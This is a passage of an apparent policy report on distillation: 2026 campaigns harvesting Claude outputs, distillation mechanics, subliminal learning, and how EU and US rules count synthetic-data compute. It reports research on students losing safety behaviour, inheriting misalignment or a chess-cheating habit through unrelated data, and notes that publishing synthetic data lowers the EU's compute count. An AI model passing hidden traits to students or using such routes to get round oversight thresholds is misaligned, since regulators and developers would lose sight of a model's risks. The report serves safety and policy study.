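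### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The experiments above involve one student model and a known dataset. The evidence from industry covers far more data, but nobody outside the companies knows what the student models were like before and after training.

In its memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of OpenAI and other US labs, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

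The labs seem to have targeted specific capabilities. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished responses. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

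Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The main fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. Lambert therefore thinks these two larger campaigns could have meaningfully improved the labs' models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

The numbers then grew quickly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused accounts linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted many more by September. The table gives Anthropic's figures and the daily averages calculated from them.

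| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

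In one fortnight DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as in the whole campaign that Lambert had dismissed. Lambert's judgement was reasonable for the February figure, but it no longer applies to what DeepSeek was doing by the summer.

Only Anthropic can see this traffic, and it wants the US government to act against these companies. Anthropic's counts are also weak evidence of the data's quality. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese users buy access to Claude through resellers at discounts of 70% to 90%. Some resellers keep logs of the conversations and sell them to Chinese developers as training data. Others quietly pass requests to a cheaper model while charging for Claude. A developer who buys such logs may be training on students' homework questions, or on answers from a different model.

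### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone can download, and claimed that it rivalled the best Western models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

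Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a world record, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary with CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

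Xia's timeline is weaker than it sounds. According to Uren, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US government had lifted export controls on Fable 5 and that customers would have their access restored, so some people must have been using the model before 1 July. But Lambert, who has no obvious stake in defending Moonshot, also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, given the timing.

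The argument about Fable also leaves out the older Claude models. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, many of which could have come early enough to help K3. The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3 learned from Fable specifically. A joint lab could face the same problem if a member's national lab released a strong model soon after receiving a file, because the other members would find it hard to show how much of the model's ability came from that file.

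### How much distillation explains

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review published in November 2026, covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It shows that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.

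Officials and researchers disagree about how much these methods matter. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop (2026) that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

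Toner takes the second view. Distillation can let a developer speed up or skip certain stages of training, but it cannot produce a whole model. Toner thinks public information leaves unclear how much distillation contributes, but that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Lambert adds that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, and points to the excellent reinforcement learning that Chinese labs have described in their papers. Cheung, who is much more critical of the Chinese labs, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models at the start of the review but "not decisive" at the end.

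Anthropic's tighter safeguards offer a rough test of these views. In its October update, the company reported early results in which distillers could harvest 90% to 99% less data and 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is central to the Chinese labs' strategy, their progress should now slow noticeably.

There are some signs of this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. But this is one anonymous account of one delay. New US limits on access to overseas computing took effect on 19 November and could delay the launch further, so the two effects will now be hard to separate. Z.AI also released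 a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. If that is right, it is a real advance in model design.

On present evidence, Toner's view is more convincing than the agencies'. The agencies have shown that the campaigns are large, but a large campaign can still contribute only modestly to a model that also needs good engineering and a lot of computing. However, these doubts are about whether distillation explains the progress of a whole industry, while a joint lab has to judge a single file. Lambert thinks distillation is probably most useful when a developer moves into a new subject where another lab is far ahead, such as research-level physics. An unreleased model is likely to be ahead in such subjects, since otherwise its abilities would not be a concern.

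### What a joint lab could put in one file

A file that the joint lab made as training data could teach a student much more per token than most of what these campaigns collected. The campaigns had to disguise their questions and spread them over thousands of accounts, which Anthropic kept closing. The joint lab's staff could run the teacher for as long as the computing budget allowed. They could have it attempt each question 50 times, keep the attempts that passed a check, and add the failed ones with an explanation of what went wrong.

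A lab could also choose the prompts to suit the student. In *s1*, careful selection raised the share of the gap closed from 30% to 70% with the same number of questions. If the lab could test the recipient's student first, it would know which questions the student nearly gets right, and could have the teacher write thousands more like them. An outsider can do some of this, but only with questions that get through the provider's filters.

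The largest advantage is probably access to the traces. A provider hides them from customers, but a joint lab has all of them on its own computers and would have to decide to leave them out. It could also record the teacher's score for each possible next token, which customers rarely see in full.

Such a file could be small. The million chemistry solutions in the earlier example, with full traces of 10,000 tokens each, would total 10 billion tokens, about half the size of Olmo 3's main fine-tuning dataset. According to Anthropic's figures, Alibaba's accounts averaged more than a million exchanges a day with Claude in the summer of 2026. If the members watched only for unusual volumes of traffic, as a commercial provider does, they could easily miss such a file.

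How much a student model would gain from the file can only be estimated from separate pieces of evidence, because companies that report distillation campaigns publish the number of exchanges but not the students' results. The gain would also depend on the recipient. A government agency with no training team might use the file for reference, while a member state with a strong national lab could have a better chemistry model within weeks. To limit this gain, the joint lab's members could remove the reasoning traces and send only the final answers. That would leave the national lab with far less to train on, though the agency could still look up reactions.

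## Distilled models: how a smaller model learns from a larger one

A joint lab can also do the training itself and send out only the finished student model. In that case, its staff can train the student on the teacher model's logits, the raw scores the teacher computes for every possible next token.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, named this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They proposed training a large model first and then transferring its knowledge to "a small model that is more suitable for deployment", because the best models could be too expensive to run for a large number of users. Distillation was thus, from the start, a way to get a model's abilities out of the lab.

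### The loss, with a three-token example

Suppose the teacher reads "The capital of Australia is" and has only three tokens to choose from. It gives Canberra a logit of 4, Sydney 2 and banana 0. To turn these into probabilities, the model divides each logit by a number called the temperature, T, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the three numbers so they add up to 1. The temperature is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

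| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| banana | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training example contains only the right answer, Canberra. From the teacher's scores, the student can also learn that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than banana. At a temperature of T = 1, the student can learn little of this because both probabilities are small. At T = 2, the ranking of the alternatives is much clearer.

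Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which in distillation has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy with the correct token + T² × KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct token at T = 1. It is 0.14 if the student gives Canberra 0.87, and 0.69 if the student gives it 0.5. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities.

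Suppose a student has the right answer but the wrong ranking: Canberra 4, Sydney 0, banana 2. Its cross-entropy is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, so ordinary training doesn't penalize it for ranking Sydney below banana. The KL part does, by 0.20 at T = 1 and by 0.62 at T = 2 after multiplying by T², so the higher temperature gives the mistaken ranking three times the weight.

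Softening the probabilities also weakens the correction that the student receives, and the factor T² compensates for this. In this example, the correction to Sydney's logit is 0.10 at T = 1 and 0.006 at T = 10. Multiplying the latter by 100 raises it to 0.60. Hinton and colleagues show that at high temperatures the correction shrinks roughly as 1/T², and that training then amounts to making the student's logits equal the teacher's. In practice they gave the cross-entropy part a much lower weight than the KL part. A lab can also drop the cross-entropy part and train on text for which nobody knows the right answer.

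Their tests used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set and an ordinary smaller network made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's softened scores, which closes about 91% of the gap.

They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. After they adjusted a single number to correct the student's underestimate of how often 3s occur, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the scores the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. If a joint lab deleted every question about pathogens from a training set but kept the teacher's logits for everything else, the student might still learn about pathogens. Handwritten digits are a very simple case, but the mechanism isn't specific to them.

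Logits take up a lot of space. The million chemistry solutions in the earlier example came to 10 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a full set of logits for those solutions would fill about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. If the lab kept only the 32 highest scores at each position, the logits would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

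### On-policy distillation and co-distillation

When a student trained only on the teacher's text makes a mistake, it is in a position that the text never covered. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models, notes that the student would rarely produce the teacher's text by itself.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead of the teacher. The teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token in that answer. Training lowers the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher gave a lower probability than the student did, and raises it for tokens to which the teacher gave a higher one. For example, if the student with the wrong ranking writes "banana", which it gave a probability of 0.12 and the teacher gave 0.02, training lowers the 0.12.

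*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for on-policy distillation, a KL divergence with the two models swapped. The formula is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it penalizes the student mainly for writing things that the teacher would not, and much less for good answers that it never tries. The version that needs the least computation scores only the token that the student wrote. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) compares 16 candidate tokens at each step and uses the method earlier than usual, in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. The student continues passages of ordinary text for up to 512 tokens. The teacher's probabilities provide all the feedback, so nobody has to check whether the continuation is right.

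The teacher generates no text in this method, so a rule about synthetic data might not cover it, just as it might not cover grades. If a member's national lab trained the student and sent its drafts to the joint lab for scoring, the joint lab would be running an answering service, though one that returned only numbers. Halting use of the teacher would stop this training at once, whereas a student training on a stored file of the teacher's outputs could continue.

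*Miles v0.1* explains that the teacher and student must split text into the same tokens, though the teacher may be much larger and have a different design. A recipient whose model uses another vocabulary would have to work around this limit to use such a service.

In co-distillation, the student learns from the teacher's scores during pretraining, while it is still learning to predict text, rather than afterwards. The teacher may still be in training too.

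### Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher that Meta never released

Meta did this with its Llama 4 models. It announced three of them in *The Llama 4 herd* on 5 April 2025 and released two. All three are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only some of the model's weights.

| Model | All weights | Weights used for each token | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Still in training |
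| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Anyone could download it |
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Anyone could download it |

Meta co-distilled Maverick from Behemoth, a model that used about 17 times as many weights on each token. The training loss combined the correct tokens with Behemoth's scores, and the balance between them changed as training went on. Because Meta did this during pretraining, the same runs of Behemoth could serve both models, and Meta ran Behemoth separately only on new data.

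According to Meta, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of tests, and an experimental chat version scored 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. Meta credited the co-distillation with substantial improvements, but it didn't report how Maverick would have scored without a teacher. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* adds that Maverick had other teachers, which Meta did not disclose. So Behemoth's abilities clearly reached the public through Maverick, but it is unclear to what extent.

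Meta never released Behemoth itself. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, wrote in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it and that the release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later". According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had finished training it by July but put off the release because of disappointing internal results, and testing had reportedly stopped. In August a New York Times report, summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), said that Meta's AI team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch. Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, in April 2026.

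Shelving Behemoth did not affect Maverick, whose weights had been public since April. Meta shelved Behemoth because it was not good enough, so the decision raised no concern about what Maverick had learned from it. But the order of events would be the same if a joint lab co-distilled a student and then found something alarming in the teacher. The lab would have released the student before it finished training the teacher, let alone testing it, so halting work on the teacher would be too late to prevent the student's release.

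### Google's Flash models

Google's practice suggests that such students are now routine. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three people who named distillation in 2015, said on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026 that distillation can bring a smaller model very close to the performance of the largest one. He added that for several generations of Gemini, the new Flash model had been as good as the previous generation's larger Pro model, or substantially better.

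That compares a student with an older model rather than its own teacher, so it doesn't measure what the student lost in distillation. But a joint lab can use it to estimate how long a restriction on a large model is likely to matter. If members blocked a model but let the lab use it as a teacher, a small, cheap model with about the same abilities might be ready within one model generation.

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). If Google used 3.5 Pro to teach 3.6 Flash, this would be another case like Behemoth, but the order of release isn't evidence that Google did so.

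Google also sells distillation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* lets customers in an early-access programme train a student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's final answers and from its raw reasoning, which providers usually hide. The Frontier Model Forum counts this kind of authorised distillation as a legitimate use, and mentions adapting models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. A joint lab worried about pathogens would need to look most closely at students specialised in the life sciences.

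### Quantised copies

A distilled model is a new model with its own weights, which it learned in training, whereas a quantised model is the original with its weights stored less precisely. The two are sometimes confused because both are easier to run than the original. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, which is enough for about 65,000 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so software that quantises a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest one.

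Rounding Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks them from about 218 gigabytes to about 55. Meta says the 4-bit version fits on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Rounding loses some accuracy, but it needs no teacher model and hardly any computing, and the number of weights stays the same.

A joint lab should therefore treat a quantised copy as the model itself. If a member asked for "a smaller version" of a halted model and the lab sent a 4-bit copy, the lab would be releasing the halted model's weights in the ordinary sense of the words, so the two-thirds vote on releasing weights would apply. A lab can also use both methods, for example by distilling a student and then quantising it to run on a laptop.

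### What students keep and lose

Students keep much of their teacher's ability, but unevenly. The speech-recognition student that Hinton and colleagues trained in 2015 kept more than 80% of the improvement gained by combining ten models. DeepSeek's largest student came much closer to its teacher in mathematics than in science. Students keep safety behaviour less reliably, and in several recent experiments they lost it even without being trained on anything harmful.

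In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a student on a medical model's answers and then gave it 50 prompts that asked for harmful medical help. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, more than the teacher (33) or the student model before training (23). This is weak evidence about what students learn from a safe teacher, because the test had only 50 prompts and the teacher itself gave unsafe answers to two thirds of them.

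*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same direction of change across several families of models. Distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the standard text that wraps each prompt during training made the problem worse. The students had already learned to refuse such requests, and training on the new data weakened that behavior, so the lack of refusal examples in the data cannot be the only explanation.

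Training a student model on its teacher's refusals doesn't always make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after learning from the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, even though attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws, and that a student which sees only the refusal cannot learn the reasoning behind it.

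Safety behaviour can pass to a student when researchers design the distillation to transfer it and check the result. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that the researchers had steered towards refusing, so strongly that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. They applied on-policy distillation to selected parts of the student's behaviour, and the student learned safer behaviour without becoming unhelpful. A joint lab could not rely on the teacher's safety case for the student, and would have to test the student separately before any vote on it.

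### Subliminal learning: traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. In one prompt, they gave it 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asked for up to ten more values. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the teacher's base model, on the prompts and the numbers, without showing it the instruction about owls. Finally, they asked the student in many different ways for its favourite animal. In one test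 with a teacher told that it loved cats and 25,800 lists, the student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

Student models have also become misaligned, meaning they behave in harmful ways their developers did not intend, after training on numbers, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It applies when the teacher and student start with identical weights, the teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, and the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's weights then cannot move away from the teacher's, and will normally move towards them.

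A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Let its answer to a question about numbers be a + b and its answer to a question about cats be a, and start both weights at 1. Training the teacher on cats raises a to 1.1, which also raises its answer about numbers from 2 to 2.1. The student starts with the same weights and trains only on the numbers question, with the teacher's 2.1 as the target. Training raises both of its weights equally, to 1.05. The student's answer about cats therefore rises from 1 to 1.05, half as much as the teacher's did, without any training on cats.

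The same reasoning works for billions of weights. If d is the teacher's change in weights and J is the table of how much each weight affects the outputs the student sees, those outputs change by Jd. To copy them, the student moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction and d is the squared length of Jd, which cannot be negative and is zero only if the teacher's training did not change those outputs.

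If the student started from different weights, table J would be different, and the correction that fits the numbers might not change its answers about cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes another demonstration of the effect, in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has some extra outputs that mean nothing and aren't trained directly, but they shift as the teacher learns the digits. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to reproduce only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. It becomes able to recognise digits without having seen any.

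The theorem covers a narrower setting than the experiments. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as describing what happens near the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it assumes a single training step and cannot guarantee what happens over thousands. Whether the effect survives real training has to be tested by experiment, and experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results.

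### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that this transfer of traits from teacher to student is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given before a conversation. In one setting, a student whose teacher was fond of wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and in 13% when given none, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

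Feng and colleagues traced the first of these results to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. The smallest add-ons need a much larger rate, and they transferred the trait best when the rate was tuned for each rank. Training all the weights did fail with 25,800 lists of numbers, where the student named cats only 3% of the time, but it worked well with 500,000 lists. Repeating a small file many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples. The transfer also grew stronger with the standard penalties that developers use to keep a model close to its original state, though one might have expected them to prevent it.

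The evidence increasingly suggests that the second claim, that teacher and student must share a base, is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on filtered numbers from teachers with an animal preference. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table covers small Pythia models with 160 million weights, except in the last row, where either the teacher or the student is from the OLMo family.

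| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design and different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

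The effect appears in every row, so it does not require a shared base, though it is far larger with one. These models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had begun to decline.

With on-policy distillation, by contrast, an animal preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base. Much of this transfer occurred because the teacher's scores for each position covered animal words, even though the text contained no animals. When the researchers left those words out of the scores, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

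A related effect can pass a preference from one family of models to another through ordinary written answers, even after filters have removed every mention of its subject. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in such text, and that human readers and AI judges could often spot them. Reading the data carefully is therefore still somewhat useful when the teacher and student have different base models.

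Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether a more worrying trait, misalignment, passes from teacher to student. They trained teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and had students from the same base model learn from them on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned when they trained on the teacher's text, and more strongly so in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scored text the students had written. The prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the students, but the teacher determined where it appeared. An aligned teacher could also restore good behaviour in the same broad way.

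### Abilities can pass through unrelated data as well

A joint lab would worry more about a student model picking up skills than preferences, such as a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills pass from teacher to student in the same way, using students that were copies of their teacher's base model.

One teacher learned to count letters in a string of words, raising its accuracy from the base model's 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed every prompt or answer about spelling or counting letters. A student trained on the rest counted correctly 59.8% of the time. In the first version of the experiment, a control student trained on the base model's own answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's wording.

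A harder test used a skill that no model could have seen before, predicting the output of a small network that the researchers had filled with random numbers. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher reached 0.92, and the student reached 0.38 after training on unrelated word lists and answers. A simple linear formula fitted to the real data scores 0.27, so the student had learned a little more than such a formula captures. But the student learned the skill only when it received the teacher's 32 highest scores for each token. When it trained on the text alone, it scored 0.00.

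Students trained on number lists also learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They did so for 23.5% of these prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Other students learned to cheat at a computer chess game, and did so in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. The students' rates were always well below their teachers'. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

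### Why reading the data cannot clear it

A joint lab should be concerned about a quite ordinary case. Suppose its members approve a model by a two-thirds vote and publish the weights, and one member's national lab starts to build on them. Meanwhile, the joint lab trains the same model further, finds that the new version can help design pathogens, and halts it. Before the halt, the new version had written a million answers to everyday questions. The national lab asks for those answers. Reviewers read them all and find no biology in them.

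The reviewers could not tell from reading the file whether it was harmless, because the teacher and the student share a base model. In the letter-counting experiment, a reviewer could have read all 11,000 answers without finding anything about letters. The file might well be harmless, since counting letters is much easier than designing a pathogen, the base model could already do some letter counting, and none of these experiments involved a dangerous skill. Paraphrasing the answers in the file might not help, because Askin and colleagues note that subliminal learning has survived paraphrasing.

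Members could learn more by asking which model wrote the file and which model will train on it. If the two share a base, the joint lab could run the test itself. It would train two copies of the published model, one on the file and one on the published model's own answers to the same questions, and compare their knowledge of pathogens. It would have to try several training methods, because the 87% and 3% in Feng and colleagues' experiment came from the same 25,800 lists, and a good result would cover only those methods. The lab should also leave out the logits, which everyday users of such a file don't need.

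A simpler solution in this example is to have the published model answer the questions. If they really are everyday questions, it can probably answer most of them, and its answers would give the national lab nothing it doesn't already have.

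## How current laws and draft treaties count synthetic data and distilled models

Lawmakers mostly use training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which AI models to regulate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it roughly tracks a model's capability. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability, because a student model needs far less compute than its teacher did. Whether a law covers the student therefore depends on how much of the teacher's compute the developer has to count toward the student's total.

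Suppose a joint lab trains a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model uses 2 trillion weights for each token. Before the members halt it, the model writes 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the data takes 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The lab then trains a student with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 2 trillion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this run takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100 chips working at half their top speed, the run would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

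| Rule | Amount counted for the student | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the lab keeps the synthetic data private | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| EU, if the lab publishes the synthetic data | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ordinary general-purpose model |
| New York, original text | $6.7 million | $5 million | Frontier model, if it is about as capable as the teacher |
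| California, and New York as amended | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No export licence needed |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

None of these results depends on whether the members had halted the teacher, or why.

### Synthetic data in the EU's count

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models and will follow its own guidelines. The Commission's question-and-answer page still listed the guidelines' thresholds in April 2026.

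A text-generating model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it is among the most advanced models and poses a systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

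Developers count only the compute that directly adjusts the model's weights toward the 10^23 threshold, but all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities toward the 10^25 threshold. The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the latter. If the data is not public, developers must count the compute used to generate it, including the data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a data generation experiment doesn't count if it fails completely and the developer discards all the results.

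In the example, the lab has to add the 8 × 10^24 FLOP that the teacher used for writing to the 6 × 10^24 of the student's own run. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The student's run leaves room for only 4 × 10^24 more, which the teacher would use to write 1 trillion tokens. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, but a reported total just under 10^25 would be off by about 40%.

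The lab would exceed the threshold by much more if it trained the student on the teacher's scores for every token, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. The teacher would then have to process all 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't discuss this method, but it excludes only the compute used to *train* a teacher, so the compute used to run one to produce scores for the student presumably counts.

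### Why publishing the data lowers the total

If the 2 trillion tokens are publicly accessible, the lab can leave out the compute that produced them. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This makes sense for a developer who collects text from the web and cannot tell which pages a model wrote. The exclusion also covers a lab that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used, though the reason is much weaker in that case.

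The joint lab could therefore publish the file and lower its student's compute total to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, even though anyone could now train on the halted model's outputs. If the lab also released the student under a free and open licence, it would be exempt from most of the remaining duties, such as writing technical documentation for the authorities, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A lab committed to open science, like the European Future AI Initiative, might publish its synthetic data on principle and get the lower total unintentionally.

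The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its compute, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could designate a student that performed nearly as well as its teacher. But the Commission must first investigate and reach a decision, whereas a provider has to act without being asked once its model crosses the compute threshold.

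The threshold can also catch a student that isn't especially capable. Its provider may then argue, with evidence, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission will compare it with the best models at the time. This argument might well succeed for a 100-billion-weight student in late 2026. The provider must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safety filters, because the Commission considers these a way to manage a systemic risk, not a reason to think there is none.

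### The teacher's own training, and the question of whether the student is a new model

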